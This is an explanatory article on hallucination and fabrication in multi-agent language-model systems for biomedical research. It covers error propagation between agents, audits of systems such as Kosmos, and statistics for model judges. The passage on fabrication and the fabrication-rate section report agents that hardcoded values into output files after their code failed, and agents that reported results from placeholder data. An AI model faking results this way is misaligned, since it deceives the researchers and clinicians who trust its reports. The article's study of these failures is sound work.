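# Reducing hallucination in multi-agent language model systems for scientific and biomedical research

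## What is a multi-agent research system, and what counts as a hallucination in its work?

A multi-agent research system is a group of programs, each built on a language model, that divide a research task and pass their results to one another. These systems now search the scientific literature, analyse patient records and molecular data, propose hypotheses and write papers. Some of what they write is false. A paper may cite a study that does not exist, give a survival figure that no calculation produced or describe an analysis that was never run, in the same fluent prose as the correct parts. Researchers call this hallucination. The word covers several faults, and a check that catches one can miss the others.

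### From a language model to a team

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. It takes some text, called the prompt, and produces a likely continuation piece by piece. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, which produces a chatbot such as ChatGPT. On its own, a model produces only text, so it cannot open a hospital's records or run a statistical test.

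An agent is a language model that has a role, instructions and usually some tools, and that works over several steps. The tools are programs, such as a search engine for papers or an interpreter that runs code. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names the tool and its settings. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next step. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define an agent by this loop, in which a model uses a growing history of actions and results to pick its next action. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Artificial Intelligence agents for biological research*, exclude programs that answer in a single turn, or fetch documents once and then answer, because these programs neither break the task down nor change their plan when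 a result comes back. This distinction matters when interpreting the evidence on hallucination, because much of it comes from asking single models single questions.

In an invented example, a hospital wants to know whether colon cancer patients who take quenorin, an imaginary diabetes tablet, live longer than those who do not. It has the records of 600 patients and the published paper of an earlier trial. One agent searches the literature, another analyses the records, another drafts a report and another reviews the draft. An orchestrator, which may be a fixed program or another agent, splits the task, assigns the parts and passes results on. An aggregator produces the final answer from the other agents' outputs. One agent can be both orchestrator and aggregator. An aggregator need not check the outputs it receives, and in one design that Kim and colleagues tested, it joined them without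 comparing them.

One reason to divide research among several agents is that a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Hundreds of papers plus the output of a long analysis can exceed that limit, and software then cuts the agent's history. Dividing the work also lets agents use different tools. Spieser, Balapour and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis*, describe teams in which a planner breaks up the request and each specialist has its own database or software. Builders also want to separate reviewing from writing. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, compare medical agent teams to a tumour board, the meeting at which specialists discuss a cancer patient's treatment. They see the benefit in disagreement that people can inspect, but warn that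 each added agent brings new ways to fail.

Splitting the work has a drawback, because agents learn what the others have found only through messages, which leave things out. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams given comparable computing budgets, in 260 configurations using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a financial analysis benchmark, where agents could study company filings, news and operations in parallel, teams under an orchestrator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on the last, every type of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. None of the six benchmarks was biomedical, but the quenorin study includes both parallel and sequential work. A literature search is easy to split, but a survival analysis is not, because an early choice about which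 patients to include affects every later number.

### Who sees whose output

Researchers call the pattern of connections between agents the topology. In a pipeline, each agent works on the previous agent's output, so the analyst receives search notes and the writer receives the analyst's numbers. In a panel, several agents answer the same question without seeing one another's answers, and an aggregator combines them by a vote or a written synthesis. In a debate, the agents read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In a hierarchy, an orchestrator assigns parts of the task, reads the results and decides what happens next.

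The names of these patterns vary between papers. Kim and colleagues call the panel "independent", the debate "decentralized" and the hierarchy "centralized", and they add a hybrid in which agents under an orchestrator can also message each other. Real systems often nest one pattern inside another. Spieser and colleagues describe designs in which a fixed workflow controls the overall order of steps while a team of agents conversing freely handles one step.

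### Seven ways for the draft to be wrong

The draft on quenorin reports its main result as a hazard ratio, the death rate among patients on the drug divided by the death rate among the others. A value below 1 favours the drug. The table lists seven faults the draft might contain.

| Fault | Statement in the draft | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction of known facts | Quenorin is a form of insulin. | Pharmacology references describe a tablet with no insulin in it. |
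| Unverifiable claim | Many cancer doctors already prescribe quenorin to slow tumours. | The available references neither support nor refute this. |
| Contradiction of the supplied source | The earlier trial found longer survival. | The trial paper in the team's files reports no difference. |
| Self-contradiction | The summary gives 600 patients, the methods section 540. | Both numbers describe the same group. |
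| Fabricated work | Leaving out smokers did not change the result. | No agent ran that analysis. |
| Misattribution | The hazard ratio for death was 0.74. | The analysis produced 0.74 for the tumour's return. For death it produced 0.81. |
| Silent analysis error | The hazard ratio for death was 0.81. | The code ran, but it counted time on the drug wrongly. A sound analysis gives 1.02. |

In the silent analysis error, the draft matches the output exactly, but the analysis is wrong. A patient who starts quenorin ten months after diagnosis must have survived those ten months to receive the prescription. Code that counts them as time on the drug wrongly attributes that survival to quenorin, an error epidemiologists call immortal time bias. The code runs without crashing, and the result of 0.81 looks believable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes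 the general problem that software tests establish that code behaves as the test requires, whereas research needs the code to establish the scientific result that the paper reports.

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes two overlapping classifications of hallucinations from the literature. The older one separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something that cannot be verified from the source. The newer one separates factuality errors, judged against real-world facts, from faithfulness errors, judged against the input, the instructions or the rest of the same answer.

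Researchers disagree about what "hallucination" should cover. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to any plausible falsehood. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, restricts it to text that is inconsistent with the input or the model's training data, and separates it from factual error. Under that definition, the insulin sentence is a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the training data, and an answer that is merely out of date is not one. Such differences affect published scores. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that comparisons across benchmarks partly reflect differences in definition.

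As a working definition, a hallucination is a statement presented as fact that conflicts with, or lacks support from, the evidence it should rest on. The two contradictions, the self-contradiction, and the unverifiable claim are hallucinations in the strict sense that the surveys use. Fabricated work and misattribution also fit the definition once the team's own files count as evidence, but they have no obvious place in classifications that compare text with a source document or with the world. The silent analysis error is not a hallucination under this definition, because the writing agent accurately reported what the code produced and the mistake is in the code.

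A research team still has to guard against all seven, because a wrong hazard ratio misleads a doctor wherever it came from. But the checks have little in common. A pharmacology database reveals the error in the insulin sentence, but it has no data on this hospital's 600 patients. A comparison with the analyst's output files flags 0.74 but not 0.81.

### What "fabrication" means

Papers on hallucination use the word "fabrication" in at least two ways. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a detail added to a summary "fabricated" if the source cannot confirm it, such as a sentence about Europe's largest rainforest in a summary of an article on Paris. This is close to the unverifiable claim in the table. *PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents try to reproduce physics papers, uses "data fabrication" for something more serious. Agents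 wrote plausible simulation code, ran into errors or slow performance, and then filled the output files with hardcoded values, simplified approximations or hand-fitted curves. The files had the right format, so the fabrication was hard to detect from the final output alone.

From here on, fabrication means reporting a result, source or piece of work that never existed, as when a system cites a non-existent paper. The sentence about doctors prescribing quenorin is instead an unverifiable claim, and it may turn out to be true.

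Fabrication is also hard to prove. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced numbers in papers that AI agents had written on problems in the computational and physical sciences. When a number was missing from an agent's files, they labelled it "not found" rather than fabricated, since the agent might have computed it without saving it. Misattributed numbers were the more common fault, and they are easy to miss. In one paper, an agent reported a result of 0.1000. A simple search finds that value 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match is a configuration setting unrelated to the reported result.

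### Why models produce fluent falsehoods

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking research, notes that pretraining favours coherent text over accurate text, and that the training material mixes truth with error and fiction without labelling them.

Cleaner training text would not remove the problem. Kalai and colleagues proved this by linking the writing of true statements to an easier task, that of sorting true statements from false ones. Any language model can serve as a sorter: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and reject it otherwise. A model that rarely generated falsehoods would have to sort well. So where sorting is hard, generation must go wrong, and their bound says by how much:

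error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error) − (valid statements ÷ false statements) − δ

The sorting error is measured on a test set in which half the statements are true and half are false. δ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pretraining. Birthdays illustrate the bound. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of valid to false statements is tiny. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so a sorter can't work out a date missing from its training text. A related result applies to facts that the training text mentions only once. If 20% of the birthdays in it appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of patients in a little-known drug trial is probably a similar kind of fact.

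In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

The bound applies to a model at the end of pretraining. Later training can make "I don't know" a more likely answer, and a search tool can supply the missing fact. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that tests counting only correct answers reward guessing over admitting ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human raters, whose preferences developers use in later training, often favour confident answers over hedged ones. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) credits Xu and colleagues with a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The proof does not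 estimate how often a model will err on a particular task, such as a survival analysis.

### When a false statement becomes another agent's input

A person who receives a false answer from a chatbot can check it, but in a multi-agent system the answer goes straight into another agent's prompt, alongside the real evidence. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count messages from other agents, along with documents and tool results, as evidence to which an agent should be faithful. An agent can therefore be faithful to its input and still be wrong. Suppose the search agent misreads the earlier trial and notes that quenorin lengthened survival, and the writing agent copies the note correctly. Because the draft matches the notes, a reviewer would have to check the trial paper to find the error.

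The claim may then seem better supported as more agents repeat it. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) describes how a false claim reappears in several agents' outputs until the agents treat their agreement as a sign that it is correct. Shared memory can have a similar effect. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an unchecked claim stays in the store and other agents reuse it. The result is false consensus, agreement that comes from shared errors or deference rather than independent checking. Xie and colleagues measure it by whether the average probability that an agent has adopted the false claim rises above a set threshold and stays there for several rounds. They count silent reliance as adoption, so if the writing agent recommends quenorin because of the earlier trial, it has adopted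 the claim even if it never mentions the trial.

Experiments so far differ on whether false claims spread between agents. Jamshidi ran a mixed group of six agents through five rounds on 1,317 general knowledge questions. Without any defence, the "reproduction number" of false claims, a measure borrowed from epidemiology, was 1.08, just above the level at which spread sustains itself. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, instead passed answers along chains of two or three agents. When they tracked individual claims from one agent to the next, 54.6% of the transitions corrected or weakened a false claim and 7.3% made one worse. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because later agents deleted or wrongly changed correct information.

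The fall in the hallucination score is weaker evidence of correction along the chain than it looks, because it could also come simply from ending with the model that scored best. Of the three models in the experiment, GPT-5.3 appears to have always gone first and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct always last. LLaMA's average score exactly equals the score for the third position in the chain, and GPT-5.3's average equals the score for the first.

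Topology seems to matter too. The best-known figures come from Kim and colleagues, who report that errors grew 17.2-fold in panels whose aggregator only joined the outputs, and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. These figures use the text that the agents generated along the way to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, rather than how many answers were wrong. The teams failed tasks at roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent.

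## How is a biomedical research task divided among agents?

A biomedical research system usually has to plan the work, retrieve data, analyse it in code, search the literature, combine the findings and write them up. Systems differ in which agent does each job and in what information the agents pass to each other. That information matters a great deal for hallucination, because an agent can only check what it receives.

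### From request to report

PoSyMed, a platform for analysing molecular and clinical data (Süwer, Chervontseva and colleagues, 2026), typically handles a request in four steps. First, a summary component condenses the conversation so far into a short text. A planning agent then breaks the request into subtasks, such as fetching data, analysing an uploaded file, searching the literature or choosing the next tool, and assigns each to a specialised agent. These agents write their results into a shared record, the PlanState, which later agents can read. Finally, a separate agent writes the answer using only the user's prompt and the consolidated record.

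The table shows how the invented quenorin study moves through these jobs. Each handover is free text, a structured record with named fields, or a file.

| Step | What it passes on | How a false statement can enter or drop out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Subtasks, as free text or a structured record | The plan asks for "survival" without saying whether that means death or the tumour's return. |
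| Data retrieval | A file of patient records | The query misses patients whose records use the tablet's brand name. The file looks complete. |
| Analysis in code | Output files and a summary in words | The code counts time on the drug wrongly. The summary gives 0.81 but not how the code counted. |
| Literature search | Notes with references | The notes present a result for one subgroup as the result of the whole trial. |
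| Synthesis | A structured record or free text | The agent combines two true findings into a causal claim that neither supports. |
| Writing | The report | The writer drops "in this small sample", and the claim becomes general. |

Free text is the riskiest of the three forms, because each rewrite can remove the detail that would have revealed a mistake. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tests an extreme case, in which each agent receives only the previous agent's text, without source documents or a record of where statements came from. It reports that 24.6% of false statements escaped detection at the first boundary between agents and 89.3% at the last. The material was numerical and financial, so the rates may not apply to medicine. *AgentAsk* (2025) proposes that the receiving agent ask about a doubtful value, such as a suspicious unit, at the handover.

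### Three designs

PoSyMed guards against hallucination mainly by limiting what its agents can do. A workflow is a graph in which each node is one published version of a tool and each link connects a named output to a named input. The platform checks that each linked output and input are compatible before anything runs. If a required setting is missing, the agent asks the user for it and stops instead of guessing.

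Süwer and colleagues tested 20 tools and ten workflows on PoSyMed, and all of them ran as specified. This is evidence that the platform executes tools and workflows reliably, but not that its scientific conclusions are correct. They also posed 120 questions to the agents, using four small open models from the Gemma 4 and gpt-oss families. A model judge, whose obvious mistakes the researchers corrected, rated the final answers highly. But the agents often skipped expected steps, sometimes including fetching or analysing the data. Süwer and colleagues interpret these omissions as sensible shortcuts. They may be, but someone reading only the final answer, even a correct one, could not tell whether any analysis supported it. The evaluation did not compare PoSyMed with any other system.

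M-Reason, a system for cancer research, divides the work by source of evidence. *Biomedical reasoning in action* (Wysocki, Wysocka et al., 2025) describes three branches that run in parallel. One reads CIViC, a database of clinical evidence on cancer variants. Another reads PharmGKB, which covers how genes affect responses to drugs. The third uses g:Profiler, a tool that finds which biological functions are over-represented in a list of genes. In each branch, one agent writes an analysis, and an evaluator approves it or returns it with comments, up to a fixed number of rounds. Another agent then merges the analyses into a report, which three reviewer agents must all approve. The orchestrator is ordinary Python code without a language model, so it cannot reword the findings it passes on.

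This separation keeps a misreading of PharmGKB out of the CIViC branch, at least until the merge. However, the merging agent sees only the evidence that each branch judged relevant, so it is unlikely to recover a finding that a branch discarded. Wysocki and colleagues tested the system on lists of 13 to 82 genes, with up to 81,627 words of evidence, and ran each list five times. The system highlighted the same genes each time and produced the largest report about 135 times faster than a person could read the evidence. Neither result measures whether the reports were true, since a system that misread a database in the same way on every run would also be consistent.

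Biomni instead gives most of the work to one agent. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) equipped this agent with 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases in *Biomni*. A separate model call first selects the tools a request needs, which keeps the agent's context short. The agent then writes a plan, carries out each step as code, reads the output and revises the plan. Across eight realistic research tasks, its average number of steps ranged from 6 to 24 per task. It answered 74.4% of a set of database questions correctly, compared with 40.8% for a general coding agent and 74.7% for human experts. By July 2026, more than 10,000 laboratories were using a prototype, according to Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026).

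A single agent both writes the code and interprets its results, which avoids some handovers but not all. Many of Biomni's database tools contain their own language model, which turns a plain-language question into a database query and can misread the question. The distinction between one agent and several is also not always clear. *A Research Agent for All Biology*, an article about Biomni, describes a second copy of Claude Sonnet 4 that judges whether each intermediate output followed a proper procedure or was made up, and can make the agent repeat the step.

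In one of Biomni's case studies, the agent analysed 458 files of glucose and skin temperature readings from 30 people and reported that skin temperature rose by an average of 2.19°C after a meal. Someone should have questioned this result, because the median rise was 1.10°C and the highest was 15.56°C. Huang and colleagues present the variation between people as a sign of different metabolic types. A loose sensor or a move to a warmer room seems a likelier explanation for a 15°C rise than a meal, and a few such values would pull the average well above the median. The medical reference service epocrates reports that Biomni's makers warn of plausible but wrong outputs and want a scientist to verify the work.

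None of the three evaluations compares these designs on the same task, so they cannot show whether dividing the work reduces false statements.

### Kosmos and the audit of its statements

Kosmos, built by Edison Scientific, is a much larger system, and outside scientists have checked a sample of its statements one by one. A researcher supplies a dataset and a broad objective. In each cycle, Kosmos launches up to ten tasks in parallel, each for a copy of its data analysis agent or its literature search agent. It adds summaries of their results to a shared structured record, which the company calls a world model, and then queries the record to choose the next tasks (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025, *Kosmos*). Robin, an earlier system from the same group, shared much less information between its agents. Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses without analysing experimental data.

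A Kosmos run lasts up to 12 hours. On average, it includes 166 data analysis tasks and 36 literature tasks, in which agents execute 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. Kosmos then writes three or four reports. Every statement in them cites either a paper or a notebook, a file that holds code and its output. The shared record keeps this many agents working on the same question, but it stores summaries, so an error in one can affect many later tasks. A person can use the citations to trace a statement back to its source.

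To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked expert scientists to mark each as supported or refuted. The scientists did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The counts below are whole numbers calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Implied count | What the evaluator did |
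|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | Repeated the analysis independently |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | Looked for support in published work |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | Judged whether the conclusion followed from findings assumed to be correct |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | |

The synthesis figure comes from very few statements. If we treat them as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 77%. The instructions were also fairly lenient, because a data analysis statement could pass even if the evaluator's numbers differed somewhat, and a literature statement could pass even if parts of it remained inconclusive.

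Each discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims, so at the audited overall accuracy of 79.4%, about five of them would be wrong, with nothing in the text to mark which ones. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

The audit also describes a system that Edison has since replaced. White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) call it "Legacy Kosmos" in *How We Built Kosmos*. The new version is a persistent agent that writes its own code, talks to the researcher during the work and calls subagents that share its file system. They report no new accuracy figures.

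### Why synthesis is a different problem

Mitchener and colleagues give examples of refuted statements from a study of the brains of cooled mice. In one, Kosmos reported a strong correlation between a group of membrane lipids and carnosine, a small molecule found in the brain. The evaluator repeated the analysis and found no significant correlation. The agent had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice. Another statement, drawn from the literature, was that carnosine has a specialised role at the cell membrane. The evaluator pointed out that carnosine dissolves in water and found little support for the claim.

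The synthesis example failed differently, because its conclusion would not follow even if all three percentages behind it were correct. The lipids in question made up 31.0% of their class in the cooled mice, 30.0% in mice that the researchers kept warm, and 30.6% in untreated controls. Kosmos concluded that the brain was remodelling its membranes in a way that could help protect it from the cold. But the controls did not differ significantly from either of the other groups, and the evaluator doubted that such a small change could matter.

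A person can check a data analysis statement by redoing the calculation and a literature statement by reading papers. A synthesis statement is harder to check. Citations can lead the reader to each finding, but the inference that connects the findings is in neither the notebook nor the paper. The truth of a synthesis statement depends on whether the effect is large enough to matter, what else could explain it and which analyses are missing. Mitchener and colleagues attribute the low score for these statements to a tendency to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important.

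The 57.9% is also generous, because the evaluators had to assume that the underlying findings were correct. If a conclusion rests on one data analysis, and errors in the analysis and in the inference are independent, the chance that both are sound is 0.855 × 0.579, or about one half.

ChatDRex, a system that looks for new uses for existing drugs, shows a similar gap between running a tool and explaining its output. It comes from the same Hamburg group as PoSyMed and has a similar planner and shared record. Süwer, Bagemihl and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Conversational Multi-Agentic Network-Driven Disease Module Identification and Drug Repurposing Prediction With ChatDRex*. The agent picked the right tool 97% to 99% of the time for three network analysis tools, whose output the system returns unchanged. A fourth tool produces statistics on what a set of genes has in common, which the model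 has to put into words. Human experts judged only 66% of these answers accurate when the model was gpt-oss:20b. Tool choice and answer accuracy are different measures, so the drop doesn't show precisely how much error interpretation adds, but it suggests that interpretation is a place to look for errors.

### Twelve handovers

Suppose a study needs twelve handovers and each one passes on correct content 98% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that the whole chain is intact is

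0.98¹² ≈ 0.78

So about 22 studies in 100 would contain at least one error, even though each handover looks reliable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives the chance of a run without errors as pᵗ, for t steps with reliability p, assuming the same reliability at every step, independent errors and no self-correction. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that, at 99% reliability per step, this chance falls below one half at 69 steps.

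Checks raise the share of chains that stay intact, and how much depends on when they happen. If a check after every handover catches and repairs half of the errors, reliability per handover rises to 99%, and 89% of chains stay intact. At the escape rates in *The Hallucination Snowball*, about 94% of chains would stay intact with a check after each handover, which misses 24.6% of errors. A single check at the end misses 89.3%, so only about 81% would stay intact, barely more than with no check. These last two calculations assume that the system repairs every error it finds and never changes something that was right.

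When agents share errors, more chains survive overall, but the remaining failures can be harder to detect. Suppose nine questions in ten are easy and agents never fail on them, while on the tenth each handover succeeds only 80% of the time. Average reliability is still 98%, but now 91% of chains are intact because the errors cluster in the hard questions, where only 7% of chains survive. A verifier built on the same model will probably struggle with those questions too, and if it can only spot errors on easy ones, it will find nothing to correct.

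Mitchener and colleagues had the Kosmos data analysis agent retest one of the system's own findings, a claim about ageing neurons, five times on the original data. All five runs supported it. Repeating an analysis guards against random errors, but the runs can share a mistaken assumption about the data. The team therefore also tested the claim on new data, which is a better test, although the same agent still did the analysis. All five runs on mouse data from another research group supported the claim, as did four of five on human data.

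Measured runs depart from the simple formula in both directions. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of software requests, GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of individual steps when they were tested separately. If errors were independent, it would complete about 35% of 20-step chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because the test did not re-grade every intermediate step in a chain, and part seems to be real skill. In the other direction, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites 2,518 recorded runs in which agents seldom noticed what they had got wrong, and many runs never got back on track after the first error. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long agent tasks, concludes that runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet predict which.

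In a team, the outcome also depends on whether the receiving agent rejects, revises or adopts the error. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) includes these responses in its model of how errors spread. The 78% is best treated as a baseline for thinking about a design. Predicting how often a particular biomedical system will fail would require measuring that system's handovers between agents.

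### Limiting errors before any check

Giving each agent only the material its job requires is one way to reduce the number of errors that a verifier has to find. Biomni selects a few tools from hundreds, and PoSyMed's final agent never sees the other agents' discarded attempts. But narrowing the context can also remove information that an agent needs. *The Horizon Gap* describes how automatic summaries can drop a constraint from the start of a task, because the constraint does not come up again until an agent violates it. In the quenorin study, the dropped constraint could be an instruction to exclude patients who had already relapsed.

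Typed outputs, which must have named fields and a set format, prevent another group of errors. If the analyst has to fill in an outcome, an effect size, a number of patients and the path of the output file, software can detect a missing value and stop the run. M-Reason's agents exchange such records in JSON, a common text format, and PoSyMed blocks connections between tools whose formats do not match. However, these checks do not catch a wrong value in the right format. For example, the field for death would accept a hazard ratio of 0.74 or 0.81, regardless of which is correct.

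Agents should have read-only access to source data. Otherwise, an analyst that removes smokers from the patient table for one test may leave later agents with 540 patients and no sign that there were once 600. PoSyMed applies a similar rule to software. Nobody can alter a tool version after publication, and each run records which input data it used. Protected reference values can also override a faulty calculation. In a solar cell study, the instructions to Kosmos said that it had previously miscalculated a measure of cell performance from raw curves, and that it should use the values in the supplied summary table if the two disagreed. This worked around a silent analysis error, but only because someone had already discovered it.

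Fixed workflows go further and take some decisions away from the model. For example, data-to-paper takes its agents through a set sequence of steps from a dataset to a manuscript. ChatDRex provides some evidence that constraints help. Its database agent breaks a question into typed parts, matches names to database entries and builds the query within a known structure. On 174 questions, with the model qwen3.6:27b, its accuracy was 0.76, compared with 0.42 for a standard method of generating database queries. The test covered retrieval from one database, where the permitted structure was known in advance.

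Research often lacks such a structure, which is the argument for letting agents plan freely. A fixed workflow for survival analysis repeats its designer's mistakes in every study and cannot adapt to unusual data. Huang and colleagues found that Biomni, which plans in code, outperformed a more restricted version of itself by 20.4% on average across eight tasks. White and colleagues report that Edison gave up hand-made tools because by 2026 models wrote code well enough to work without them. Other systems also plan freely but let a person intervene. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes one that can either run alone or pause at selected points. It correctly answered 48.8% of the open questions on BixBench, a test of computational biology, which was more than earlier systems did.

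## How is fabrication measured, and how common is it?

Published fabrication rates for research agents range from under 1% to 80%. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of biomedical agents, about 35 of 4,863 cited identifiers did not exist. In *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), an agent reported results from synthetic or placeholder data on eight of ten machine learning tasks. These rates don't conflict, because the first is a share of citations and the second is a share of whole projects. Any such rate also depends on how accurate the checking is.

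### Claims, answers and papers

The finest unit in common use is the atomic claim, a statement of a single fact that someone can check alone. The sentence "Among 600 patients, the hazard ratio for death was 0.81" contains two of them. An evaluator splits each text into atomic claims, checks every claim against the evidence and computes the claim-level hallucination rate:

rate = (1 ÷ T) × Σ (false or unsupported claims in a text ÷ all claims in that text)

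The sum runs over all T texts. If one draft on quenorin has 4 bad claims out of 40 and another has 6 out of 20, the rate is the average of 10% and 30%, or 20%. Pooling the claims would give 10 out of 60, or 17%, because the longer draft would count for more. The two methods can differ much more than this. In *OpenBioRQ*, 15.9% of all citations pointed to the wrong paper, but the average of the models' error rates was about 30%. DeepSeek-V4 supplied most of the citations, and GLM-5.1 had a much higher error rate.

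Clinical studies often count whole answers rather than individual claims. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* reports the share of cases in which the model's response contained at least one hallucinated item. This rate rises with answer length. If 2% of a system's claims are false and errors are independent, about 40% of its 25-claim answers will contain at least one false claim.

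A claim-level rate also gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong hazard ratio counts the same as a wrong page number. If a draft has 4 bad claims out of 40, adding 40 trivially true claims halves the rate.

An evaluator has to look at the code and logs to find out whether anyone repeated the quenorin analysis with smokers excluded, because checking each claim against the literature cannot detect fabricated work. Studies of research agents therefore use rubrics, which are lists of specific questions that an evaluator answers from the paper and its files. A typical question is whether the number of runs in the paper matches the number in the logs.

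Experts can also repeat the work themselves, as they did for the 102 Kosmos statements. This is the most accurate check, but it is slow. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs two hours for one notebook of data analysis. At that pace, rechecking the 55 data analysis statements would take about 110 hours if each needed its own notebook. Most larger studies use a model as the judge and compare its verdicts with people's on a sample.

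### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement flatters a judge when faults are rare. Suppose a model judge and a person each mark 10 of 100 claims as false. Even if both chose at random, they would agree on about 82 claims, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 90 of the 100 claims, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44. This is a fairer description of their agreement than 90%, because each marked ten claims as false but only five of those were the same. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

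Human annotators don't always agree either. Two annotators for Alfaqeeh and colleagues judged whether each of the same 48 numbers traced back to the right result. Their kappa was 0.75, which rose to 0.89 after one corrected four labels that broke the written rules. That annotator also relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the original labels, and the kappa between the two rounds was only 0.56.

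Model judges seem to do worse on medical text. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* tested six open models on detecting hallucinations in clinical summaries. Their consistency scores with radiologists ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on the model and the prompt. The models missed hallucinations and flagged text that had none.

### How an imperfect judge distorts a rate

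Misses and false alarms have different effects, and kappa does not separate them. Sensitivity is the share of false claims that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of sound claims that it correctly leaves alone. Together they determine the rate that a study reports:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a judge has 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and 10% of the claims it checks are false. It correctly flags 9.5% of all claims and wrongly flags another 18%, so the study reports that 27.5% of claims are false. About two thirds of the flagged claims are actually true. These errors also make improvements look smaller. If a new check halves the actual rate of false claims to 5%, the reported rate falls only to about 24%.

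With this judge, the reported rate is too high whenever the true rate is below 80%. False alarms distort the reported rate most when real faults are rare, and they can also come from checks that don't use a language model. The first automated check in *OpenBioRQ* counted failed web requests as missing records, which overstated the number of invented citations more than tenfold.

Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

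true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.275 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ 0.75 = 0.10. Epidemiologists have long used the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges under its older name, the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

The correction needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which researchers have to estimate from claims that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include the uncertainty in those estimates in the final figure. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 claims, and people have labelled a separate 100 false and 100 sound claims. The paper's large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0% to 20% around the corrected 10%.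 Most of that width comes from uncertainty about specificity, which is estimated from the sound claims, so labelling 180 sound and 20 false claims instead would narrow the interval to about 2% to 18%. The paper suggests choosing the mix after a small pilot.

When the judge is weak, the corrected estimate is too imprecise to be of much use. Its variance grows with the inverse square of sensitivity + specificity − 1, according to work cited in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). That quantity is 0.75 in the example, and halving it would roughly double the width of the interval. At zero, the judge flags sound and false claims equally often, so its verdicts carry no information. The same paper distinguishes calibrating a judge once from calibrating it separately for each model. A judge may detect one model's errors more reliably than another's, and a shared correction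 would then distort the comparison between them.

Researchers can also measure a checker's sensitivity by planting errors. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) extracts 50 claims from each of three systems' reports, including Kosmos's, and corrupts some of the claims. An auditing agent then tries to find the corrupted claims, once with the records of the run and once with the report alone. The evaluator knows exactly which claims were corrupted, but planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones agents make themselves.

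### Into the Unknown

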